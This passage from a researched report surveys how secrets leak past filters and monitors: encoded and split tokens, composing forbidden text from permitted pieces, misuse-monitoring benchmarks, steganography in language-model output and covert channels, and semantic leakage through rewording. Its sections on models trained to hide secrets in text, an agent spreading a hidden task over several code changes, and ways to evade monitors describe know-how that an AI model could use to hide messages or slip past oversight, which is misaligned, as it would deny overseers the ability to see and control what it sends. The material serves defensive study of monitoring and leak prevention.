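or about one in 380. A million such strings would leave some 2,600 pieces of readable nonsense. Longer strings cause much less trouble, since thirty random bytes are all printable about once in ten trillion tries. The Gitleaks tests include a forty-character hash made up entirely of base64 characters, which the decoder has to leave unchanged.

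Whether readable nonsense causes a false alarm depends on the rule applied to it. Four random bytes spell `ald_` once in 256⁴ tries, about 4.3 billion, and Alder's rule then requires forty more characters. Decoding adds practically no false alarms to a rule like that, which may be one reason GitHub blocks encoded tokens by default. Rules without a fixed prefix have much less protection against false alarms, so GitGuardian's check on the variable name helps there.

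Flagging every string that looks encoded, without decoding it, causes many false alarms. The scanner that raised the most false alarms in Gorijala's test used general patterns, including one for base64-shaped strings, which matched even the names of standard programming components.

Decoding is a good way to catch distinctive tokens that are leaked by accident, and its drawbacks are modest. It does little to stop someone who chooses how to encode the token, and it doesn't help when a token arrives in parts.

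### The unit of inspection

Splitting means spreading information over several pieces so that no piece the scanner inspects contains the whole. Whether something is split therefore depends on the scanner. A token that runs over two lines is split for a program that tests one line at a time, but intact for one that tests whole files. A mail scanner may inspect one message at a time, and a chatbot's filter may inspect a single reply or a whole conversation.

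Splitting also happens by accident. According to Josefsson, the mail format limits base64 lines to 76 characters, so a token inside an encoded attachment may well continue on the next line. Scanners that look for both halves of a credential, as TruffleHog did in Mishra's test, have a related problem when the halves are in different files.

Scanning a larger unit catches these cases, but the scanner has to hold more text and wait longer before it decides. If Alder has the token on file, it can also store fingerprints of short passages from the token and search for those. Eight characters drawn from 62 letters and digits allow about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so if eight consecutive characters of the token appear in a message, they almost certainly came from the token. Shorter passages appear by chance more often, and nearly every message contains some single letter of the token, so no test of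 a one-letter piece alone can tell a leak from ordinary writing.

### Permitted pieces and a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues turned this observation into a general argument about filters on language models. A complex text w consists of simpler expressions e₁, e₂, …, eₙ and a structure S that says how they fit together:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A policy that forbids w will usually still have to permit the expressions. At the extreme, they are single letters, and a model that couldn't produce letters would be useless. A filter that checks one output at a time can confirm that each expression is permitted, but it has no access to S, which may exist only in the user's head, or to the other expressions, which the model may have produced in separate conversations.

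Suppose a company called Alder makes envelopes and keeps its glue recipe secret. Its chatbot must not give out the recipe, but it may tell a customer with allergies what the glue contains, a shipping firm the proportions that determine how to label a drum, and a visiting school class the order in which the factory mixes the ingredients. Each answer has a good reason and none breaks the rule on its own, but someone who collects all three has the recipe.

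Glukhov and colleagues point out that Isaac Asimov used a similar loophole in his fiction, where several robots each perform a harmless act and together poison someone. They also consider a filter that permits only two outputs. In theory, a user could still extract a text one bit at a time through yes-or-no questions, if the model could follow the instructions and nothing blocked the questions.

The argument has less force in practice, for reasons the paper itself gives. The user must already know the structure and which questions to ask. Letters are useless to someone who doesn't know what they should spell. Someone collecting Alder's glue recipe must know that a recipe consists of ingredients, proportions and order, which is common knowledge. For other subjects, S may be the hard part. The danger therefore depends on the case, and it may be greater when another program assembles the outputs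 automatically.

One defense is to restrict the model to a fixed list of approved exchanges and check every combination in advance. Glukhov and colleagues say this could take an unreasonable amount of computation. Even a list of 100 approved answers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰.

### The older problem of database queries

Since the 1970s, database researchers have studied how permitted answers can be combined to reveal a forbidden one. Suppose Alder's staff database does not reveal anyone's salary but gives the average for any group of at least five people. A department has ten members with an average salary of 40,000, so together they earn 400,000. The nine members other than the director average 38,000, so together they earn 342,000. The director therefore earns the difference, 58,000. Both queries are allowed under the rule, and would still be allowed if the minimum group size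 were nine.

The database could record past queries and refuse the second one. That fails if two colleagues ask one question each and share the answers. The refusal can also reveal that the missing number would have completed something.

Another approach is to add random error to the answers. An average that could be wrong by up to 500 would still be a useful guide to pay in the department. But multiplying the average by the number of people also multiplies the error. The two totals could be wrong by 5,000 and 4,500, which leaves the director's salary anywhere between 48,500 and 67,500. Differential privacy, a mathematical framework from 2006, develops this idea by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the published answers. The limit has to cover all the answers together, since anyone who gets enough answers to the same question, each with a new random error, can average the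 errors away.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that filtering a language model's answers one by one repeats an earlier mistake in privacy research. Researchers once hoped that removing names from a data set would make it anonymous, but then found that unusual combinations of the remaining details identified people.

To measure how much a series of answers gives away, the paper compares a recipient's confidence in the forbidden answer before and after:

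leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Suppose a competitor knows that Alder will merge in June 2027 and thinks all thirty days equally likely. Learning that the merger will fall on a Thursday leaves four possible dates, so the competitor's confidence in the correct one rises from 1/30 to 1/4, and the leakage is about 0.73 bits. Learning only that it will fall in the first seven days of the month would leak about 0.30 bits. Together the two facts identify the date and leak 4.91 bits, nearly five times the sum of the separate figures.

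A limit on each answer must therefore allow for a recipient who already has the other piece. "Thursday" gives log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, to someone who knows it is the first week. The paper defines its limit this way, using the worst case over a collection of possible recipients. If no answer leaks more than ε by this measure, k answers leak at most kε, plus an extra term when the answers depend on one another in certain ways.

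The paper also describes a mechanism that would respect such a limit. The model gives its real answer with probability t and otherwise an empty one, where t is ε divided by the most that one exchange could leak. If that maximum is 2.81 bits and Alder tolerates 0.281, users get a real answer one time in ten, so honest users lose nine-tenths of the value on those questions. Spreading a fixed total limit over more exchanges makes t even smaller. The paper also proves a more general bound, under which a user whose legitimate question overlaps with the forbidden one must lose some useful information.

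These results show what a guarantee would require, but they are far from ready for use in a product. A provider would need a list of forbidden questions and some description of what every plausible recipient already believes. Alder could perhaps produce both for one date, but nobody could do so for everything a general chatbot should not reveal.

### Inspecting outputs together

Without a guarantee, a company can still look at outputs together and hope to notice a pattern. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures how much this helps. Its test includes 582 transcripts in which a user splits a harmful task for an AI agent into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, and 583 harmless transcripts. Language models acting as monitors gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10. Each monitor could raise an alarm on at most 10% of the harmless transcripts.

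They also marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. An alarm inside the window is early enough to prevent the result and late enough to have a basis. One monitoring model produced these figures, with the alarm threshold set separately for each of the last two columns:

| What the monitor received | What it judged | Harmful transcripts flagged | First alarm inside the window |
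|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation | The tasks taken together | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |

The first and third rows make the fairest comparison, because those monitors judged the same thing and differed only in how much of the conversation they received. Receiving the rest of the conversation raised detection by 16 percentage points. Almost all the badly timed alarms came too early, often in response to preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves.

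Allowing a 10% false alarm rate is generous. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, then among 10,000 conversations the second monitor would catch nine or ten harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only around 1% of the conversations it flagged would be harmful. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm took place.

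A language model wrote nearly all of the conversations apart from the users' requests, and Pramod and colleagues say that good results would not be evidence about a determined adversary. They cite work by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Simply giving the monitors more history did not help, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught the hidden task.

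What a company has to store depends on the kind of secret. For the token, Alder needs only a record of which parts have been sent outside the company, and it can delete that record when it cancels the token. Replacing tokens often therefore shortens the time it must keep each record. For the merger date, it must keep the record until the announcement. Forbidden content has no original to check against and no expiry date, so Alder would have to keep the conversations themselves. Comparing all the messages would also be impractical. At 10,000 messages a week, a year's archive would contain about 135 billion pairs, and a secret could be spread over more than two messages. Alder would also have to protect the sensitive text in the archive, and keeping it would be a form of surveillance of the people who wrote it.

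Every conversation in this test was a single session. If a user opens a new session for each request, the monitor has to connect the sessions through the account, and a second account breaks that connection. Alder can avoid this problem for its own token by counting every fragment that leaves, whoever receives it, because very few harmless messages contain one. This doesn't work for a forbidden subject on a public chatbot, because thousands of unrelated people ask about glue ingredients or shipping labels, and pooling their questions would make nearly everyone look suspicious. Checking identities makes extra accounts harder to get, but the provider still has no record of what the same person asked a competitor's chatbot.

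## Steganography and covert channels

In the cases so far, the text contained at least part of the secret, though perhaps encoded or in pieces. A message can also reveal a secret without containing any of it. Writing even a dull business letter involves many small choices, and the recipient may know in advance what each choice stands for.

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its existence. A mail scanner can't read an encrypted attachment, but it can recognise one and hold it back. Steganography hides the message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a letter about envelope sizes, so the scanner finds nothing to hold back. A covert channel carries information by a route that nobody meant for communication, such as the exact time a program sends its daily report.

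### The prisoners and the warden

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, introduces the subject with cryptographer Gustavus Simmons's prisoners' problem. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden reads every letter between them. An encrypted letter would give them away at once, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look harmless. Cachin's warden only reads the letters, but Simmons's allows them because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery, so the prisoners also need proof that a letter is genuine.

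How much the prisoners can hide depends on how many different letters the warden would accept. If a letter could end equally well in any of four ways, the ending can tell the recipient which of four things is true. That is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In general, a choice among k equally acceptable outputs can carry

log₂ k bits,

and the bits from separate choices add up. Alder's forty-character token contains 40 × log₂ 62 ≈ 238 bits, so it would take 119 four-way choices. The merger date would take only three, because to a rival who already knows the month it is worth about 4.9 bits, as in the earlier example.

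A scanner that approves outputs one at a time can't detect this. All four letters belong to the permitted set P, so the filter passes any of them unchanged. The information lies in which of the four the sender picked, and the scanner receives only that one. Banning three of the four endings could help, since a single option carries no information (log₂ 1 = 0), but those endings are harmless in themselves.

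### Measuring how well a message is hidden

The warden could still notice that a prisoner's choices are odd. Cachin uses this idea to define security. Let P_C(x) be the probability that someone with nothing to hide would send the message x, and P_S(x) the probability that someone hiding a message would send it. The relative entropy between the two is

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

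where the sum covers all possible messages. A method is ε-secure if D is at most ε. In words, a method hides messages well if letters that carry one turn up with nearly the same frequencies as letters that don't. If D is zero, the frequencies are identical, and the warden might as well guess without reading the letter.

Say Alder's staff end half their letters with "Regards" and half with "Best wishes", while one employee who is leaking data writes "Regards" three-quarters of the time. Then

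D = ½ log₂ (0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.21 bits.

A single letter from this employee is almost no evidence of a leak. But if the choices are independent and Alder fixes the share of innocent people it is willing to accuse, its chance of missing the leak eventually falls by about 13% with each additional letter. If the employee kept to the usual half-and-half split, D would be zero, and collecting more letters would not help Alder detect the leak.

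All this assumes that the warden knows how innocent people write, and Cachin warns that the definition is only as good as the model of ordinary messages. For example, a message encrypted with a one-time pad looks exactly like random bits, so it is perfectly secure by this definition if the prisoners normally exchange random bits, which no real warden would allow.

The problem is more serious with language models. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a reliable sample of written reasoning in which a model hides nothing, and proposes measuring a "steganographic gap" instead. Two agents use the same text for some task, but only one of them can decode hidden content. If the text helps that agent much more than the other, it contains something the other can't read. This method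 doesn't need a sample of innocent text, but it requires an agent that can decode the message.

### Programs that leak through the bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the confinement problem, which is how to prevent a program written by someone else from leaking the data of the customer who runs it. For example, Alder might give its customer list to an outside supplier's program that plans delivery routes. Bad routes would give Alder evidence for a complaint, but if the program secretly passed the list to the supplier, there would usually be no sign of it.

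The program could save the list in a file that its owner can read, or send it in a message. Lampson also describes less obvious routes. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program could encode data in the amount. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, while another program on the same machine measures the slowdown. Lampson calls the bill a "legitimate" channel because it is meant to carry information to the owner, and reserves "covert" for channels such as the slowdown, which were never meant to carry information. Hiding data in the bill is therefore closer to steganography.

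Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak. A bill can carry about 10 bits if the amount has 1,000 possible values, but only about 3.3 if it has ten. Lampson's full solution is to let the customer work out the bill from published prices, as with a purchase order, which the supplier can accept or refuse. To prevent leaks through the slowdown, the operating system would have to make the program's load follow a pattern that the customer sets, if necessary by slowing the program down or creating pointless disk activity. Computer scientists later developed a related formal concept, noninterference, which the section on theoretical limits explains.

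Lampson expected that enforcing such a pattern could take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting the rate of the leak as a less demanding alternative. Steven Lipner's 1975 reply was more pessimistic. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, but closing covert ones seems to slow a system down unreasonably. A defender also has to find the channels first, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could list them all in even a moderately complex system. In a recent example, a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could have let an attacker use a website's public download count as a covert channel until Anthropic fixed it, according to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) and the advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026).

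### What language models can hide

A language model can usually choose among several acceptable next words, so its replies can hide a lot of data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing methods can hide almost as many bits as the reply's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its wording is.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), most methods that hide messages in generated text need the sender and the recipient to have full access to the same language model. Models also process text in short pieces called tokens, and the recipient's software may divide a text differently from the sender's, which can garble the hidden message. Existing ways to prevent this don't combine provable security with high capacity for hidden data. One provably secure method can't hide any data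 if it has to work with the model's whole vocabulary.

Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanStego*, trained language models to hide secrets in the text they write. In their scenario, an attacker publishes such a model as a free tool for summaries or email replies. A company uses it on private documents, and the attacker recovers a secret from the text that the company sends out or publishes. In tests with 32-bit secrets, the best model passed on the entire secret in 87.4% of single replies. Another did so in 78%, and a majority vote over three replies raised that to 97%.

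The abstract reports the 87% for prompts held out of training, but the detailed results give it for prompts seen in training combined with new secrets. With new prompts, the rate fell to 56.1%. Each "32-bit" secret was four lower-case letters, which allow only 26⁴ = 456,976 combinations, or about 19 bits. That is more than enough for the merger date but far too little for Alder's token. For secrets of 40 to 64 bits, the models got only 80.4% to 88.5% of the bits right, an average of at least four wrong bits per secret.

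The compromised models were not very well disguised. Three human judges, who knew that some replies came from a compromised model, correctly classified about 80% of individual replies by majority vote, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Odd spelling and capitalization were common clues. Ordinary users would not be looking for these clues, but they might notice that the models performed worse. On a test of following precise instructions, one model's score fell 19.4% and another's fell 55.3%.

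Meier and colleagues used about 405,000 examples to train each model to leak. The results show what someone who tampers with a model can achieve, but they are not evidence that any model would do this unprompted.

*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reports smaller performance losses than earlier work in five models trained to carry 32-bit secrets. Training stopped once a model passed on more than half of new secrets in full, so the models could have reached a higher rate. Their scores on standard tests fell by only 0.8% to 6.4% on average, so poor performance is an unreliable warning sign. Inspecting the model itself looks more promising. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, gave clearly higher readings for all five trained models than for the originals.

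Models without special training can also hide short messages if a prompt tells them how. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) asked 34 models to answer an everyday question while hiding a sequence of numbers in the answer. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got the whole sequence right 54% of the time when it had four digits in total, and every time when it consisted of eight single-digit numbers. No model got a sequence of sixteen or more digits completely right.

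The perfect score is better evidence of skill than of capacity. The eight single digits had to be evenly spaced, like 1, 2, 3 and so on, and only a handful of sequences fit that rule, compared with 100 million possible sequences of eight random digits. Karpov also tested whether models could work out a problem in hidden text while openly discussing something else, and none did so reliably. Printing 400 full stops before answering helped them at least as much as trying to reason in hidden text. But average accuracy on the number task rose from 0.43 to 0.55 between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so these limits may not hold for later models.

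Most studies count a success only when the recipient recovers the message, so a low success rate doesn't prove that nothing leaked. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) points out that this measure can't show whether the sender failed to encode the message or the recipient failed to read it. The study therefore uses a fixed program to check whether the message is in the text, separately from the model that tries to read it. The check on the text matters more to a defender, because a better reader may later recover a message that this one missed.

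### Leaving fewer choices

Most defences work by reducing k, the number of different outputs that could get through. A fixed format does this directly. If Alder's delivery agent may report only "delivered", "delayed" or "lost", each report can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, but the agent can no longer explain why a parcel is late.

Some choices that can hide data can be removed without any loss to the reader. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that processes everything an AI agent sends. It always removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts data fields in a standard order. Other steps, such as replacing synonyms with one standard word, may damage legitimate text, so by default the system only logs what they would have changed.

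In Metere's test, the default mode reduced the capacity of the text channels by 60.2% on average. It closed five channels completely and left four fully open, although it flagged every message that used those four. The average is misleading because Metere assumes an attacker who knows the defence and would therefore choose an open channel. With every step active, none of the tested channels had any measurable capacity left. However, Metere designed both the attacks and the defence and ran only twenty trials per channel, so someone else's attack could do better. Full enforcement can also interfere with long pieces of code, tables and data files.

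Rewriting the whole message removes more choices at once. US postal censors did this in the Second World War. When one changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Against the models that Meier and colleagues trained, each replaced token has an even chance of corrupting a bit, and an inserted or moved token can disrupt everything after it. A light edit may not be enough, because the model can repeat the secret later in the text. Metere's strictest step has a second language model rephrase each message, but if that model is unavailable, the message goes out unchanged. Rephrasing would also be risky for Alder's contracts, where replacing "shall" with "may" changes the parties' obligations. And because rephrasing aims to preserve meaning, it would keep a remark about the old letterhead that reveals the merger.

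Rinberg and colleagues found a way to remove choices without changing the text. A language model's software uses random numbers to pick among likely words, and a starting value called a seed determines those numbers. A second, isolated computer can use the same seed to check each word. Normally only one word is then correct, so k is 1. Some room for hidden data remains because computers round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes the word. Checking finished text is typically three to ten times faster than writing it.

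On a model with 30 billion parameters, this check reduced the hidden capacity to less than 0.5%. The reported false alarm rate is below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% later in the paper. Rinberg and colleagues wanted to prevent theft of the model itself, and estimate that copying one terabyte through its replies would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Half a percent may still be too much when the secret is small, because a reply that could have hidden 1,000 bits could still hide 5, enough for the date in June. The check also assumes that the attacker has tampered with the server and not with the model. A model trained to leak would pass, because repeating its calculation would produce the same reply with the same hidden message.

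If Alder suspects the model, it can retrain it on clean examples. In the TrojanStego test, retraining on about 1,500 examples cut the share of the secret's bits recovered correctly from 96% to 65%, and no complete secret got through. After 7,000 examples, the share was 50%, no better than chance.

Message times need a separate defence. In Metere's test, rounding them left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at fixed intervals closed it but made urgent messages wait. Limits on network access, which a later section covers, can remove some other channels.

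Some capacity always remains, since an agent can convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Metere therefore also gives each destination a budget for suspicious data and delays or blocks messages that exceed it. How much this helps depends on the secret. At one bit a day, Alder's token would take 238 days to leak. If Alder replaced it every thirty days, a thief would never have more than 30 of its 238 bits, too few to log in. The date in June would leak in five days, and Alder can't replace it.

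## Rewording and inference

Unlike a hidden message, a reworded one can be understood without knowing a code. If Alder tells its printer when the old letterhead stops being valid, the printer can work out the merger date, and so can anyone else who sees the message and knows a little about the company.

Semantic leakage occurs when protected information gets out through meaning or inference, without the protected string appearing. Ma and colleagues define the corresponding goal, semantic privacy, as protecting unstated attributes that a reader can infer from a text, often with outside knowledge.

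### A token, a date and an illness

The token is almost impossible to leak by rewording. A description that identified each of its forty characters as a digit, a capital or a small letter would still leave a thief about 179 of its 238 bits to guess. A description precise enough to log in with is an encoding, like spelling the token out over the phone as "alpha, lima, delta".

A rival who already knows the month of the merger needs less than five bits of information to learn the date, so a passing remark like the one about the letterhead can reveal it. Even if Alder wrote a rule for every wording its staff could think of, someone would soon use another. Alder can hardly block the word "letterhead", because a paper company needs it for ordinary business.

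At least Alder knows which fact it wants to protect and could write it down. Suppose that Ruth, who works in accounts, is having chemotherapy and has told only her manager. The manager writes to a supplier that Ruth will be away every third Tuesday until spring, that she is avoiding crowds and so won't be at the trade fair, and that she now keeps her camera off in calls. The message doesn't mention an illness or treatment, and each detail is also true of plenty of healthy people.

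Together they say a good deal. A reader can combine clues by multiplying odds. Say that one person in 200 in Ruth's position is having chemotherapy, so the odds are 1 to 199. Say also that the regular absences are 20 times as likely for someone in treatment as for anyone else, avoiding crowds 10 times and the switched-off camera 5 times. Then

odds after = 1/199 × 20 × 10 × 5 ≈ 5,

or a probability of about 83%. The strongest clue alone would give only 9%. The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent apart from the illness, and a reader who thought of one other cause for all three would be less sure. But a scanner has no sensitive phrase to match here, and cutting the most revealing sentence would still leave the supplier at 20%, forty times the starting figure.

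### Filters that block exact copies

Language models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them, including private details and copyrighted code. The obvious protection is a filter that compares the output with the training text and blocks any copy. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a very thorough filter of this kind to see what would still get through.

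A model writes its answer one short piece of text at a time. The filter checks each piece before it is added, and if it would complete a ten-piece sequence from the training text, the model has to pick a different one. For speed, the sequences are stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that matches every stored sequence but occasionally also matches one that was never stored. It needed 1.6 gigabytes for about 800 gigabytes of training text, partly because it held only sequences that occurred more than once. The paper calls the defence perfect, which is true of the stored sequences.

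The filter made memorised outputs much less similar to the originals on average, but some remained close copies. The rule forces a change only about once in every ten pieces, and between changes the model can return to the original wording. The close copies contained misspellings, altered punctuation or the odd synonym, but a human reader would have called them the same text. Nobody had asked the models to make these changes. Ippolito and colleagues write that the models were "cheating", in quotation marks, but a model doesn't need a plan to do this. When the filter rules out the most likely next piece, the second most likely is often a trivial variant that leads straight back into the passage.

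Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, had a simpler filter at the time, which blocked suggestions that overlapped with public code by roughly 150 characters. Near-copies also got past it, sometimes in response to ordinary requests. In models with no filter, counting near-copies as well as exact copies raised the measured amount of memorised text by up to a factor of two. That factor is rough because the researchers chose the cut-off for a near-copy by looking at examples.

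How much a near-copy matters depends on the secret. A private letter reveals just as much if it contains a spelling mistake. Alder's token with one wrong character is useless until someone corrects it, but with forty positions and 61 alternatives for each, there are only 2,440 possible corrections, and a thief could try them all on a login page that doesn't limit attempts.

### What ordinary text gives away

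Unlike the memorisation studies, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) used text with no secret in it to copy, so there was no original to compare the output against. Language models were given comments that real people had posted on Reddit, a discussion site, and had to infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer up to 95% of the time.

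The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the test set as 520 profiles hand-labelled with eight attributes, including age, occupation, birthplace and relationship status. GPT-4 scored 84.6% overall. Because people supplied the labels, the score mostly measures how often the model agreed with a careful human reader. Some attributes, most obviously sex, are also much easier to guess than others.

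Language models make a larger difference than the survey suggests. It concludes that the risk isn't unique to them and that they merely speed it up, but Staab and colleagues put the saving at a factor of 100 in cost and 240 in time, so four hours of human investigation would take a minute. Hardly anyone would spend four hours working out the income of a stranger who had complained online about a bus route, but at a minute each, a company could do it for everyone on its mailing list.

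*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) presents AutoProfiler, a later system that used GPT-4 in the same way and also gave each inference a confidence score. Two of the researchers checked the results separately and counted an attribute as correct only if both agreed. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 100% across the five confidence groups. These figures again depend on human judgement, in this case that of the people who built the system. Both results come from GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so they probably understate what a current model can infer.

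Staab and colleagues also reported that the usual text anonymisation did not stop the inferences. For example, a program that removed Ruth's name, her employer and the place of the trade fair from the message about her would leave all three clues, and the supplier would still know whom it was about.

### Removing the names

Hospitals and companies still rely on this kind of cleaning, called sanitisation, when they share records for research. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much private information it leaves behind.

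They first split each original record into single claims, such as "the patient lost his job last month". An imagined attacker gets three of these claims in reworded form, as an acquaintance might know them, and searches the sanitised collection for the record that fits best. A language model then compares that record with the original, claim by claim, and scores how much of it the attacker recovered. The researchers used two collections, one of patient descriptions from US medical licensing exams and one of real conversations with a chatbot.

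| Treatment of the text | Medical information recovered | Chat information recovered | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool, which blanks out identifiers | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4o removes sensitive details and rewords the rest | 67% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4o guesses personal attributes, then removes the clues, three times over | 47% | 54% | 62% |
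| New records from a model trained on the originals | 48% | 17% | 61% |
| The same, with differential privacy at its loosest setting | 10% | 12% | 42% |

According to the abstract, Azure's tool fails to protect 74% of the information. Untouched text scores 85% on the same measure, so the tool removed about an eighth of what the attacker could otherwise have recovered. Some of the 74% comes from the three claims that the attacker starts with rather than from the sanitised records, since those claims would reveal about 20% of a medical record by themselves. The result was the same for the real conversations as for the exam questions, which rarely name their patients and so contain little for an identifier remover to remove.

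The last column shows how useful the text remained after treatment, measured by the share of exam questions that a language model answered correctly from the treated patient description. With differential privacy, the model scored 42%, slightly below the 44% it got with no patient description at all. The formal guarantee is also weak at this setting. It allows one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e¹⁰²⁴, which rules out nothing in practice, so the improvement in protection must come from how the added noise changes the text. Stricter settings protected the records about equally well and made the text even less coherent.

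Xin and colleagues argue that word-overlap measures hide the problem. They are right about tools that rewrite text, but counting shared words is a tolerable check on tools that delete it. Their first word-overlap measure gave even untouched medical records a privacy score of 0.71 out of 1, mainly because it searched for the right record by matching words and the attacker's clues were reworded. With a better search step, word overlap gave the output of Azure's tool, which deletes, a score of 0.34, not far from the 0.26 given by the measure based on meaning. For records that GPT-4o had reworded, the gap stayed large, with a score of 0.66 by word overlap and 0.33 by meaning.

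Better deletion rules would only partly solve the problem. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody can write a specification for redacting private information from free text, because whether a passage is private depends on context outside it. Sanitisation can remove what its owner specifies, which lowers the risk by an unknown amount. To remove the third-Tuesday absences, the owner would have to list them before anyone knew they mattered.

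### Counting the leaks that matching misses

String matching found 88% of the leaks in one 2026 study of AI agents and 18% in another.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the higher figure in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*. They built test agents that drew on private records from a memory, a document store or a tool, and sent the agents requests designed to extract those records. Of the 200 outputs they read, 100 leaked nothing, 88 contained the complete record in a form that exact matching recognised, and 12 revealed something useful to an attacker even though exact matching found nothing.

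Those 12 are weak evidence of paraphrase. In the one example the paper prints, the agent repeated a secret phrase word for word and left out the rest of the record. Exact matching failed because it searched for the whole record, and a search for the phrase would have caught the leak. However, many of the requests demanded the exact text, which makes verbatim leaks more common than in ordinary use. When the researchers removed those demands, leakage through tools fell to 7% of trials or less on every model they tested. But that measurement counted only exact matches, so it doesn't show whether the agents stopped leaking the secrets or started paraphrasing them.

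The lower figure comes from El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, a test in which agents handle tasks in health care, finance, law and business. A typical task gives them 29 sensitive fields, of which they need three. The detector first looks for unique markers that the researchers planted in the data, then for recognisable formats such as card numbers, and finally has a language model judge whether the text discloses a protected fact in other words. On 1,000 labelled pieces of text, searching for markers alone found 8% of the leaks. Adding formats raised this to 18%, and adding the language model raised it to 93.4%.

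Much of the gap between 18% and 88% comes from what each matcher searched for. Huang and colleagues compared the outputs with the actual records, while AgentLeak's first two stages appear to search only for markers and formats. Those stages would miss a salary or a diagnosis that an agent copied word for word, and the leak would then count as the judge's find. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe 82% of the detected leaks as semantic, but some of them may therefore be plain copies. A company like Alder, which knows its own secrets, should catch much more than 18% of leaks by searching for known values, as long as nobody rewords them.

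The model judge reports a leak when the similarity between the text and a protected fact exceeds a threshold. On the examples the researchers used to choose the threshold, raising it from 0.60 to 0.85 cut false alarms from 12.4% to 1.2% of harmless texts but increased the share of leaks missed from 2.8% to 21.3%. They settled on 0.72. The paper reports a false alarm rate of 4.8% for the full detector and 6.2% for the judge alone. The full detector's rate should not be lower, because its extra stage can only add alerts, and elsewhere the paper gives 4.8% for the judge alone. The full detector's true rate is more likely to be around 6%.

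Even a good detector misses most of these leaks if it checks only the final answer. Messages between agents contained data the agents didn't need to share in 68.8% of runs, while final answers contained such data in 27.2%. The paper says that checking only the final answer misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the difference between two shares of all runs. Such a check would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked anywhere. Most of these leaks only reached another agent in the same system, so the data was shared needlessly but not yet stolen.

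### A classifier that reads the policy

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) makes the best case for semantic scanning. The program it describes inspects each request to an AI coding agent before the agent receives it. A language model reads the request together with a 106-line policy in plain English, which lists the kinds of content to stop and gives twelve examples. The model then allows the request, blocks it or sends it for review. Changing what the scanner looks for means editing the policy, which is a text file, and all the edits from the first draft to the final version took about fifteen minutes.

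Park and colleagues took some care in testing the policy. They wrote it using one set of requests, then froze it and ran it once on 927 others built from different templates. It stopped 355 of the 368 requests it should have stopped (96.5%), while the same model with a one-line instruction in place of the policy stopped only 60.1%. The policy also stopped 17 of the 559 harmless requests (3.0%).

The results also depend heavily on the model that reads the policy:

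| Model | Sensitive requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 96.5% | 3.0% | 0.67 s |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | 89.7% | 6.3% | 0.35 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 86.4% | 1.8% | 0.86 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 64.1% | 14.7% | 0.37 s |

The abstract gives a range of 86.4% to 96.5% "across four different LLMs", which leaves out the weakest of the four.

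These figures are little help in judging how the classifier handles deliberate rewording. The test did include some disguises, such as requests that passed off realistic credentials as test data, and attempts to get the classifier to ignore its rules. Attempts of the second kind made up more than a quarter of the sensitive requests in the full collection, and they need not contain a secret. But the researchers generated all the requests artificially, and they acknowledge that they did no dedicated adversarial testing, in which somebody would rephrase a secret until it passed. A later section covers FlowSeal, a defence whose content checker fails mainly on paraphrase.

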